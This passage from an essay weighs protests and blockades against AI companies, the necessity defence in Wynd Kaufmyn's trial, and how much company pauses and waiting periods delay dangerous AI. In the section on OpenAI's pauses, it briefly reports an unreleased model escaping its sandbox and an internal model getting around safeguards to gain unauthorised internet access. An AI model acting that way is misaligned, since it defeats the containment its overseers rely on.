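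The scores could also change over time. Frightening incidents make racing look worse, even to a company that expects to win, while the prospect of recursive self-improvement makes a lead of a few months look far more valuable. A promise to stop made in 2026 may therefore no longer be in the company's interest when the time comes to keep it.

### Promises that cost nothing

Critics of the demand say it is too easy to meet. A company can promise to stop if all its competitors do, confident that they never will, and get good publicity while continuing as before.

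Protesters can reply that an easy promise is one they might get. It can also do some good in a stag hunt, where doubt about the others holds each company back. Each company that promises reduces that doubt a little and draws attention to those that refuse. If all the leading American companies had promised and one Chinese company had not, negotiators would at least know whom to talk to.

The demand also tests the companies' excuse that their competitors would carry on without them. When employees of the leading developers asked Washington in July for help in pacing AI, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). That is a little unfair, because in either game a company that stops alone gets the worst result. But a company that blames its competitors for the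 race can't use that excuse to refuse to promise that it will stop if they do.

The critics are still right that a promise is weak evidence of what a company will do if the company gives up nothing by making it. The promise would be stronger evidence if the company also accepted a real burden straight away, such as letting auditors inspect its training runs before any pause began. Protesters who want the promise to do more than improve the company's image should probably ask for that too. A pause could also start much more quickly if auditors were already at work.

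Employees could make conditional promises of their own. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests surveying the staff of frontier developers to find out whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge, as a step towards a coordinated work stoppage. A single researcher who walks out is easier to replace than hundreds who walk out of every major company together. A joint walkout might work even where chief executives would rather race, although many scarce experts would have to trust one another.

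### Whether to ask governments instead

Mikhail Samin, who is also worried about AI, criticised Trazzi's demand during the 2025 hunger strikes. He thought the major companies were extremely unlikely to all agree to halt unless the US government told them to, so the promise would have no practical effect, though it might usefully show where Google DeepMind stood. Samin suggested asking the company to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

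If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, he is right about what is needed. They can't escape it by making promises, but a government can change the scores by punishing companies that race. Even in a stag hunt, a government could set the starting date, send inspectors and talk to China, none of which a company can easily do for its competitors.

But the two demands can support each other. If the companies have already said they would accept a pause, a legislator may find it easier to vote for one and harder to claim that it would ruin them. PauseAI's marchers in London made both demands, as they also called on the British government to do more. Another participant in the argument over Trazzi's fast thought the demand clever because Google DeepMind would give up almost nothing by agreeing, and its agreement would be a major publicity win for the campaign.

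Samin's suggestion is still arguably the better use of a company's influence. A chief executive who says "we would stop if they stopped" is describing a hypothetical situation, whereas one who tells Congress "please stop all of us" is asking somebody who has the power to do it, and may lose something if Congress agrees. The employees' appeal to Washington in July was closer to this second kind of statement.

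### Why block one company

A demand directed at every company, or at Congress, is not a reason to block one company's doors. The groups that most clearly want common rules have mostly avoided obstruction, while the group best known for it at first hoped to stop development directly.

Someone who wants new rules can still defend a blockade as a way to get attention. Stop AI has had trouble getting attention by milder means. When it held a press conference on the morning Kaufmyn's trial began, Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the emailed press release. Reports that Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, was going to jail spread much more widely. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) said she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. This presumably means the first to serve a sentence, since Reichstadter had been held in jail before.

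On this defence, a blockade doesn't have to interrupt the company's work. Even chaining the doors of a closed office can draw attention through a photograph and a trial. However, the extra attention has to help the cause enough to justify choosing a blockade over a march.

Campaigners who want a rule to cover every company also have a reason to begin with one. Their numbers are limited, and each company can easily ignore a demand addressed to the whole industry. Environmental campaigners have often picked out one mine or pipeline for similar reasons. In his 2018 article *Anti-fossil fuel norms*, the political theorist Fergus Green argued that bans on fracking, moratoria on new coal mines and decisions to sell fossil fuel investments could be the beginning of global moral norms against particular activities, much like those that already exist in human rights and international security. He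 expected such norms to spread between states because governments care about their standing with one another. Within a country, he expected a norm to give campaigners something to mobilise around, which would change what the government finds politically worthwhile.

A protest against one producer can help with this by giving people a specific case to judge. People can more easily judge whether a particular coal mine should open than how much carbon dioxide the world should emit. If they decide that the mine is wrong because it is a new coal mine, the same reason applies to the next one, whoever owns it. The campaign might then be worthwhile even if other mines replaced all the coal from this one. Jonathan Glover made a similar point about the scientist who refuses to develop weapons.

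For AI, this means that protesters should object to something the companies have in common. An objection to Anthropic building AI that builds its own successors applies equally to OpenAI and Google, but the complaint that Anthropic can't be trusted gives people a reason to buy from Google instead. The November demonstrators met this standard because their main demand was a ban on recursive self-improvement.

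The comparison with coal has two weaknesses. Anyone can see a new coal mine, but a company could hide how much its AI is improving itself, so it would be harder to shame companies that break a norm against it. A norm against coal also does some good even if only half the world follows it. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a norm against AI self-improvement that persuades only careful developers could leave the world worse off.

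### The necessity defence

The reply that blockades aim at rules can make protesters harder to defend in court. The necessity defence works best for people whose crime directly averted a greater harm, such as a prisoner who escapes from a burning jail or a person lost in the woods who breaks into a cabin for food. A protester who says she blocked a door to change public opinion is in a much weaker position.

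A federal appeals court ruled on this in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). Two years earlier, thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. They splashed simulated blood on the counters, walls and carpet, obstructed the office's work, and ignored orders to leave. Three of them appealed against their convictions, arguing that they had acted to prevent further bloodshed. Under federal law, they had to offer evidence that:

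1. they faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one;
2. they acted to prevent imminent harm;
3. they reasonably expected their conduct to avert that harm directly;
4. they had no legal alternative.

The judge who wrote the opinion, Robert Boochever, called disobedience indirect when people break a law, or interfere with a policy, that is not what they are protesting. The protest at the tax office was indirect because the office had nothing to do with decisions about El Salvador. Direct disobedience meant breaking the very law one objects to, as civil rights protesters did at segregated lunch counters, or preventing officials from carrying out a law in a specific case where it would do particular harm. In his example, a city council orders a suspected carcinogen to be put in the drinking water, and people who physically blocked the delivery would be disobeying directly.

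Boochever concluded that indirect disobedience can never satisfy the test, for three reasons. The most immediate harm these protesters oppose is the existence of a policy, and a court can't treat a lawfully adopted policy as a harm to weigh against a crime. Their act is also unlikely to stop the suffering by itself, because someone they don't control has to act too. In the Tucson case, Congress would have had to change its mind. Finally, they always have a legal alternative, which is to ask Congress to act. The court did not rely on the requirement of imminent harm, because it accepted that people might protest indirectly against something imminent.

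He also suspected that defendants wanted the defence mainly to air their political grievances in court. Another judge, Ferdinand Fernandez, agreed with the result but thought earlier decisions prevented him from saying that the defence was never available in such cases.

Under his third reason, the possibility that Congress will act counts as an alternative however unlikely it is, so even people who expect a catastrophe within a year must still write to their representatives. That may be a sensible rule for courts, which would otherwise have to decide which causes deserve an exception. But it doesn't settle the ethical question, which depends heavily on how likely milder methods are to work in time.

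A blockade of an AI company doesn't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI is a private company, so someone who blocks its doors to stop it building a dangerous system could compare herself to the people who stop the carcinogen. But then she has to show that the blockade would avert the harm, which competitors might still cause. Suppose that the council had ordered the same chemical from five suppliers, and the protesters blocked only one supplier's lorry. They would have stopped a delivery without protecting anybody's water. If the protester answers that she wanted to make the council cancel the order, her disobedience becomes indirect. That answer helps her against the objection about competitors but damages her defence in court.

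### The prosecution of Wynd Kaufmyn

*Schoon* binds federal courts in the western states, but Stop AI's members faced state charges, which are governed by California law. The state's standard jury instruction on necessity does not automatically exclude indirect disobedience. Defendants must show that, more likely than not, they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil, had no adequate legal alternative and created no greater danger than the one they avoided. They must also have believed that the act was necessary, as a reasonable person could have, and must not have contributed substantially to the emergency. This leaves more room for argument than *Schoon* does, but a judge can still keep the defence from the jury if the evidence for any part of it is too weak. Competitors still make necessity harder to show, because a reasonable person might doubt that blocking one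 company was necessary to prevent something that several companies were about to do.

The Stop AI case took a long time to reach a verdict. Techdirt dates the start of a jury trial for Kaufmyn, Reichstadter, Sam Kirchner and Derek Allen to 20 October 2025, and the start of an earlier trial over blockades in 2024 to January 2025. But when Kaufmyn appeared in court in 2026, Gazetteer SF called her the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so the earlier proceedings presumably did not reach a full trial. Kirchner missed a hearing in November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

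That month Stop AI's public defender served Altman with a subpoena while Altman was speaking at a San Francisco theatre. Stop AI said it wanted the jury to ask him about the threat of extinction. The group hoped to use the court to put its case to the public, which was close to what Boochever had complained about. A judge cancelled the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn still planned to argue necessity, and guessed that the trial would last about ten days if the court allowed that defence.

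The jury convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she said the verdict surprised her after Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. The Israeli news site ynet reported that the jury was not convinced that the danger she feared justified breaking the law. Gazetteer SF's account of the sentence doesn't mention whether the judge let the jury consider necessity, so it is unclear whether the jurors rejected the defence or were never allowed to consider it. Either way, a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts.

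Kaufmyn's lawyer said that the judge, Michael Begert, later dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech. Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could settle her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service.

Kaufmyn and other organisers had already begun demonstrating outside San Francisco's City Hall before that order. She told Gazetteer SF that legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies", and she hoped to win over the city's board of supervisors. This brings Stop AI closer to the groups that want common rules, and it is the sort of lawful alternative that Boochever had in mind. But the supervisors have no authority over Google's laboratory in London or DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Unless they could influence lawmakers with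 much wider jurisdiction, a local rule would not affect most of the companies competing to build AI.

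## What happened when single companies slowed or were held back

No protest has yet noticeably slowed an AI company, and estimates of how much competitors would gain if one did have so far relied on invented numbers. Other events give some idea of how rivals respond, though none was a blockade. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both halted parts of their own work, and the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market and replaced the company as a military supplier.

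A company whose work is interrupted can lose research time, sales or staff. It matters which of these each company lost, because lost sales do little at first to speed up a rival's research.

### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, in a passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

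Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland said that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

The model simulates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. To estimate a restriction's effect, the forecasters compare when AI reaches a milestone with and without the restriction. The results vary widely with the assumptions, so the forecasters report the median.

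A much simpler calculation shows how six weeks can shrink to three days. Suppose a new model would make a company's research *f* times as fast, and the company has to wait *w* days for it. In those *w* days, the company does work that would have taken only *w*/*f* days with the new model. So the wait costs it:

Days lost = w − w/f

Waiting 42 days for the new model sets research back about three days if the model would make research 8% faster, and about two days if it would make research 5% faster. In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers still have their chips and ideas, and they can keep using and improving their existing models.

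The delay of two to three days is small mostly because Anthropic itself carries on with nearly everything else, so it doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's work its rivals would replace. In the arrival-time model, the net delay can't be longer than the delay to the company, so it would have been only two or three days even if every competitor had stopped work.

Amodei could still be right that six weeks is a lot. If Anthropic's next product comes out six weeks late, some customers may buy from OpenAI or Google instead, and Anthropic could lose a lot of money without losing much research time.

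Some readers wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be about to use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making AI more capable to making it safe. That might delay its progress more than the six weeks, depending on how many moved and for how long.

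Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially as Amodei also published proposals for new laws that day, but shareholders don't seem to have expected large numbers of customers to leave.

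It is too early to say what rivals will do with the six-week delay, which runs into January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay with similar concerns on the day Amodei announced the delay. Publishing an essay requires little sacrifice from OpenAI, so we can't infer from it whether the company will use the time to get ahead.

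Judging by this case, protesters might gain days rather than weeks if they somehow held up the start of a training run while the researchers carried on with everything else.

### Waiting periods and limits on research

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement by delaying the use of each new model to develop its successor.

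The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled that the wait was only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits would then delay that point by 84 days, and only if the company made no progress while it waited. He thought it might well take fewer than six generations.

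Anthropic would make progress while it waited, so the true figure is probably lower. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explained that research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

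The simple calculation gives a similar answer if each new model makes research 1.8 times as fast. Each 14-day wait then sets research back a little over six days, and six waits set it back 37. The assumed speed-up is much larger than the 5% to 8% in the pretraining example because the waits would continue into a period when AI did most of the research and each new model mattered more. The calculation is only a rough guide, since it gives 160 days for six 60-day waits, whereas Gould and Bostock found 126.

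The effect of a restriction also depends on the milestone, as the forecasts show:

| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
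| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delay grows with each milestone because a company has to wait more times before reaching it. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, and he called these assumptions generous.

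These forecasts don't test replacement either. The delays come from researchers having to use older models, not from any response by competitors. The 60- to 90-day wait is proposed for a law that would cover every frontier company, so those figures are best read as the effect of a common rule. Only Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait. If waiting alone set Anthropic back 37 days, but a rival was three weeks behind and gained nothing from the delay, superintelligence would arrive only three weeks later.

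Häggström complained that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and other competitors did the same. He thought that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He also has a point about the 14 days, because if Anthropic can accept a two-week wait alone, presumably not every delay is pointless. But a longer wait would be more likely to use up Anthropic's lead, and then the extra days would achieve nothing unless slowing Anthropic also slowed the companies that copy it.

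Other forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected much more from limiting the research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the disclosures, and then shift computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. In one example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses for this research from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

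elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rated such a cap as about as good as making companies use older models for research, or slightly better. A cap would slow research immediately, while the rule about older models would have more long-term benefits, so the ideal would be to have both.

The year for the cap is more than a hundred times as long as the three days for a blocked doorway. This is because the cap would take away most of the chips that researchers use to make AI more capable, month after month, while a blocked doorway takes away none.

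### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice within two months. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* described a narrower, two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

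The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was slightly shorter but broader, as OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. Lotz reported that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

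Competitors did not obviously rush to take advantage of the August pause. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published on 19 August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) compared the previous few weeks to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. But the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, which could have held back all of them at once. This was one commentator's impression, and a company that releases nothing for a few weeks may still be training as fast as it can.

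Google looked much less cautious in the autumn. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that by 18 November the company had released four models in seven weeks. The first must have come out around the time OpenAI resumed its work.

The timing of Google's releases doesn't support the conclusion that it took OpenAI's place. Building a frontier model usually takes months, so Google must have been working on at least the first of these models long before OpenAI stopped. It would probably have released them anyway. In the arrival-time model, Google was already on its way to T2, and there is no sign that OpenAI's pause made T2 any earlier.

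OpenAI didn't fall far behind either, despite two pauses of under two weeks or so. When Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model in November, it put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's model third. OpenAI may have lost less research time than the pauses lasted, since staff could prepare experiments while the training runs were idle. If staff would otherwise have spent that time fixing the security problems later, the company lost even less.

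One commenter on Anthropic's delay thought that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. If so, each company lost some time but neither gained much on the other. Two companies that slow down by the same amount within a few months of each other can postpone the danger by more than either could alone, even without an agreement, provided Google isn't close enough to overtake both.

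In these pauses, OpenAI chose to stop the training runs it thought most dangerous. Protesters blockading an office can't be this selective, and would keep out safety researchers along with everyone else while the training runs carried on in distant data centres.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June

The US government interrupted Anthropic's business much more abruptly than any protester has. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic widely released Fable 5, the government told it to prevent foreign nationals from using that model and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline the same day. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the government's order its most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI.

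The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the order did not specify the concerns, and called the matter a misunderstanding. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to follow a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary vetting of new models.

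The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Presumably it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The interruption lasted about 19 days.

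Anthropic mainly lost sales. The order named only two models, so customers could still use its older ones, but those who wanted the best models had a reason to switch to competitors, and some probably did over the 19 days.

Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, recalled that after the government pulled Anthropic's models, it restricted access to OpenAI's too. OpenAI was the most obvious replacement, and because the restrictions came so soon, we can't tell how many customers it would have won without them.

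Anthropic may also have lost some research time because of the order. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that it applied to the company's own foreign employees too. They could presumably still come to the office and run experiments, but not with Anthropic's two best models. Since Claude was already writing most of the company's new code, losing access to those models could have been a real handicap. It might even have hindered them more than a blocked entrance, because programmers who can't enter the office can work at home on a laptop, but these employees would have had to use a weaker model there too.

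Still, the loss can't have been enormous. The foreign staff could still use older Claude models. By the earlier calculation, if Mythos 5 made a researcher 20% faster than the previous model did, losing it for 19 days would set that researcher back about three days. Colleagues who were American citizens would have lost nothing from this part of the order. In November, Lotz still described Anthropic as at the forefront of AI development.

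We can learn little from this case about delaying dangerous AI, because Anthropic had already built the models. Taking them off the market limited who could use them, which might matter a lot for the risk of misuse, but it couldn't postpone a capability that already existed. A blockade, by contrast, would hardly be noticed by customers, and if it delayed anything, it would be the next model.

### A new supplier for the Pentagon

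The clearest example of one AI company replacing another came in February 2026, in a dispute over military use. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on the US military's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which also threatened its business with defence contractors.

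Within hours, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for classified work. If we count only the contract, replacement was almost immediate, because OpenAI had a suitable product ready and the Pentagon wanted a supplier.

OpenAI's terms differed in part from the ones Anthropic had refused. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but Altman said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics replied that it relied too heavily on existing laws and policies, which the government could interpret loosely or change. A few days later, Altman admitted the company should not have rushed the announcement, and OpenAI added more explicit wording against spying on Americans. The new supplier was less restrictive than Anthropic, but Anthropic's refusal and the public argument over it may have made OpenAI's terms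 stricter than they would otherwise have been.

Many consumers turned to Claude after the Pentagon rejected it, and the next day it became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often that day as the day before. A one-day jump is weak evidence of how many people stayed away, and downloads of a free app bring in far less than a large government contract. But Anthropic's refusal clearly won it some customers, though it lost a very important one. At least one senior OpenAI employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

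Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures.

This is good evidence that a customer can quickly find another supplier when several companies sell similar products. Critics of the blockades could also cite it as proof that a less scrupulous competitor will always step in, but neither company had to stop any research, and OpenAI didn't have to invent anything to take Anthropic's place. If protesters prevented a company from building something that nobody had yet built, its competitors would still have to build it, which takes longer than signing a contract.

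### The threat to leave for Microsoft

Staff could move to another company almost as quickly as a contract could, at least in unusual circumstances. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to let him and Brockman set up a new AI research team, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everybody. Altman returned as chief executive within the week, and most of the board members who had removed him left.

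The staff never moved to Microsoft, so OpenAI lost at most a few days of research to the distraction. But the threat was credible enough to defeat the board. If nearly everyone had moved, Microsoft could have rebuilt much of OpenAI under another name, because it already had the chips and extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology. Few other companies could have done so; Anthropic or Google, for example, would have had to fit hundreds of new people into their own projects.

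This is the best evidence that closing a frontier developer might not stop its work for long. It is a particular problem for activists who want OpenAI shut down, because if they succeeded, every employee would have a reason to look for another job at once, and the researchers would take what they knew with them. In the arrival-time model, the runner-up would then gain more months and might finish before OpenAI would have.

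A blockade that keeps employees from their desks for an afternoon doesn't give them the same reasons to resign. OpenAI's employees were angry about losing their chief executive, and many had a lot of money at stake in a planned share sale. Employees who resigned because a protest had convinced them the work was wrong would be unlikely to go and do it at Microsoft.

### Research time lost to blockades

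No one seems to have published a measurement of how much research time an AI company has lost to a blockade. Accounts of the 2025 and 2026 blockades record how long people sat in doorways, how many the police arrested and what happened in court, but they don't show that any experiment started late.

Wynd Kaufmyn's conviction for interfering with a business, which the judge later dismissed, came closest to an official finding of disruption. But the jury could convict without finding that OpenAI had lost any research time.

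A company could fairly estimate how much work a blockade prevented by comparing the number of code changes or experiments that day with the numbers on similar days, then checking whether staff caught up the following week. Anthropic must keep some records of this kind, because it reports what share of its code Claude writes. But a developer has little reason to publish the result. It would encourage more blockades if it reported a large loss, and might find it harder to persuade a court that protesters had harmed it if it reported none.

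Without such figures, the best available comparison is with the longer interruptions of 2026. OpenAI deliberately stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and was still among the leaders in November. Anthropic had its two best models off the market for 19 days and was still at the front. Blocking one entrance for two and a half hours is very unlikely to have delayed either company by more than a few hours, and it may well have caused no delay.

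The main effects of a blockade are that the company has to pay for guards and lawyers and that employees may feel threatened or annoyed. These effects might eventually influence the company's decisions, but they don't take up research time, and they give competitors almost no advantage.

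## Whether pressure on one company reaches its rivals and the law

A blockade that delays a company by a few hours at most can still matter if rival companies change their plans because they expect to be next, or if legislators pass a law that binds them all. People who defend blockades as a way to change the rules are counting on one of these effects. Studies of other industries suggest that pressure on one company sometimes deters its rivals and sometimes helps them.

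### How rivals respond to protests against someone else

Yue, Rao and Ingram (2013), in *Information Spillovers from Protests against Corporations*, studied the two largest discount retailers in the United States. Between 1998 and 2008, Walmart proposed 2,049 new stores and faced protests against 805 of them. Its rival Target proposed 1,110 and faced protests against 74. Target usually arrived second, so it could see how people had responded to Walmart before deciding whether to build in the same area.

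For each year from 2001 to 2008, the researchers looked at places where Walmart had recently proposed a store nearby, and checked whether Target proposed one too. They counted the protests against Walmart within 15 miles over the previous three years, and adjusted for population, income, politics and many other differences between places. Overall, Target was more likely to propose a store where a larger share of Walmart's proposals had met protest. That is what critics of the blockades would expect, but the result depended heavily on the kind of protest:

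| What happened to Walmart nearby | Target's response |
|---|---|
| Local residents, merchants or politicians led a protest | Less likely to propose a store |
| A union backed a protest | No clear change |
| Protesters complained only about Walmart, for example about its chosen site | More likely, across the full sample |
| Protesters complained about big stores in general | Less likely when tested alone, but no clear change alongside the other kinds |
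| Protesters tried to cap the size of new stores | Less likely |
| Walmart often withdrew after protests | Less likely, mainly where Target did not know the area |

Yue and colleagues think Target treated the protests as information about its future customers. It could learn more about what local shoppers wanted from a protest by residents than from one by a union, which mostly showed what the union wanted. One more protest led by local people had about three times the effect in places where Target knew least, because it had no store nearby and had not recently proposed one.

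Target also seems to have considered whether a complaint applied to it. A complaint about Walmart's planning still let a competitor open a store, but a limit on the size of every new store would have kept Target out too. This supports the advice that protesters object to something all the AI companies do. It also suggests that rivals pay more attention to a proposed rule than to general criticism of the industry.

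When Target came first, Walmart was more cautious and avoided places where people had protested against Target, even if their complaints were only about Target. There were few such protests to study, but companies evidently don't all respond the same way.

The comparison with AI is loose. The researchers counted lawful actions such as rallies, petitions, public hearings and lawsuits, so their results don't cover blockades. A retailer that avoids a hostile town can build in the next one, but Google can't escape hostility to powerful AI by developing it somewhere else. A few dozen protesters outside Anthropic's offices are very weak evidence of what Google's customers around the world want. Google probably sees a small group of committed campaigners much as Target saw the unions.

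### Sit-ins and persuasion

A campaign by American students in 2009 comes closer to testing obstruction. The students wanted the clothing company Russell Athletic to reopen a factory in Honduras that it had closed after efforts to unionise the 1,300 workers there. They pressured universities, which were among the company's biggest customers. *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (Briscoe, Gupta and Anner, 2016) draws on an analysis of the nine-month campaign and interviews with activists and university administrators.

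The students began with protests and sit-ins, hoping that other universities would give in before anyone occupied their offices. A few of the targeted universities dropped Russell, but the rest did not follow. Administrators elsewhere told the researchers that universities shouldn't give in to intimidation. The students then brought workers from the closed factory to campuses to describe how the company had treated them, which worked much better, even at universities the students had not targeted. Within a year, more than 75 major universities had pledged to cut ties with Russell unless it reopened the factory, and the company gave in.

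This weakens the hope that a blockade at Anthropic will make Google change course. Google's managers may well share the administrators' dislike of giving in, and they would also have to explain any concession to shareholders. However, the sit-ins came first, so they may have made universities more willing to listen to the workers. Briscoe and colleagues think disruption can "prime the pump" by drawing attention to an issue. One campaign can't show how well the workers' tour would have gone without the sit-ins.

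It was also fairly easy for a university to agree, because it could buy its sportswear from another company. An AI company that slows down could fall behind its competitors. If sit-ins failed to spread even a change that easy, they will probably do worse at getting AI companies to slow down. Persuasion might spread further, and people who have worked at the companies may be the best ones to attempt it. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before joining the November rally, can describe the work from experience, as the factory workers did.

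### Where biotechnology went after the protests

Protests against genetic engineering in Europe had much larger effects. In the 1980s, German activists opposed its use in medicine, partly because they feared accidents and partly because it reminded them of Nazi eugenics. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) followed six German drug companies through that decade, using 18 interviews, 295 newspaper articles and company documents.

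Hoechst and Bayer, which the activists especially targeted, were among the first to enter the field but largely failed to turn their knowledge into products. Hoechst's $37 million plant in Frankfurt stood idle, and both companies moved some production abroad. Two other early starters, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, succeeded, as did Schering, which started later. BASF failed although it was not one of the two main targets, so the protests can't explain every failure. But on the whole, the targeted companies fell behind while their competitors and foreign sites did the work, which is what critics of the blockades fear.

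The protests' effect on Hoechst and Bayer is more encouraging for protesters. According to Weber and colleagues, the movement weakened the people who championed biotechnology inside the companies, divided senior managers and made the investment look uncertain. It did this without disrupting routine operations or winning managers or scientists over to its cause. These effects came before Germany had a law on the subject, and many activists were disappointed with the one it eventually passed.

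Protests might influence AI companies more easily than drug companies, because some staff at AI companies already share the protesters' fears. But a drug company that loses confidence in one technology can invest in another. OpenAI and Anthropic depend entirely on AI, so their managers are far less free to abandon it.

By the late 1990s, the movement had turned to food. Mad cow disease had shaken Europeans' trust in food regulators, supermarkets were removing genetically modified (GM) ingredients from their products, and Green parties sat in several governments. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend new GM approvals until the European Union had stricter rules.

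Research fell too. Companies and universities had to notify the authorities before they planted a GM crop in an experimental field. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, found that these notifications fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, from roughly 250 to 61. Trials were still legal, but the ministers had suspended approvals for selling GM crops, and companies presumably saw little point in testing plants they couldn't sell.

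A survey for the European Commission supports this. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that about 22% of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling research projects. The NZ Herald reported that 61% of private companies had cancelled projects, compared with 39% of universities and research institutes.

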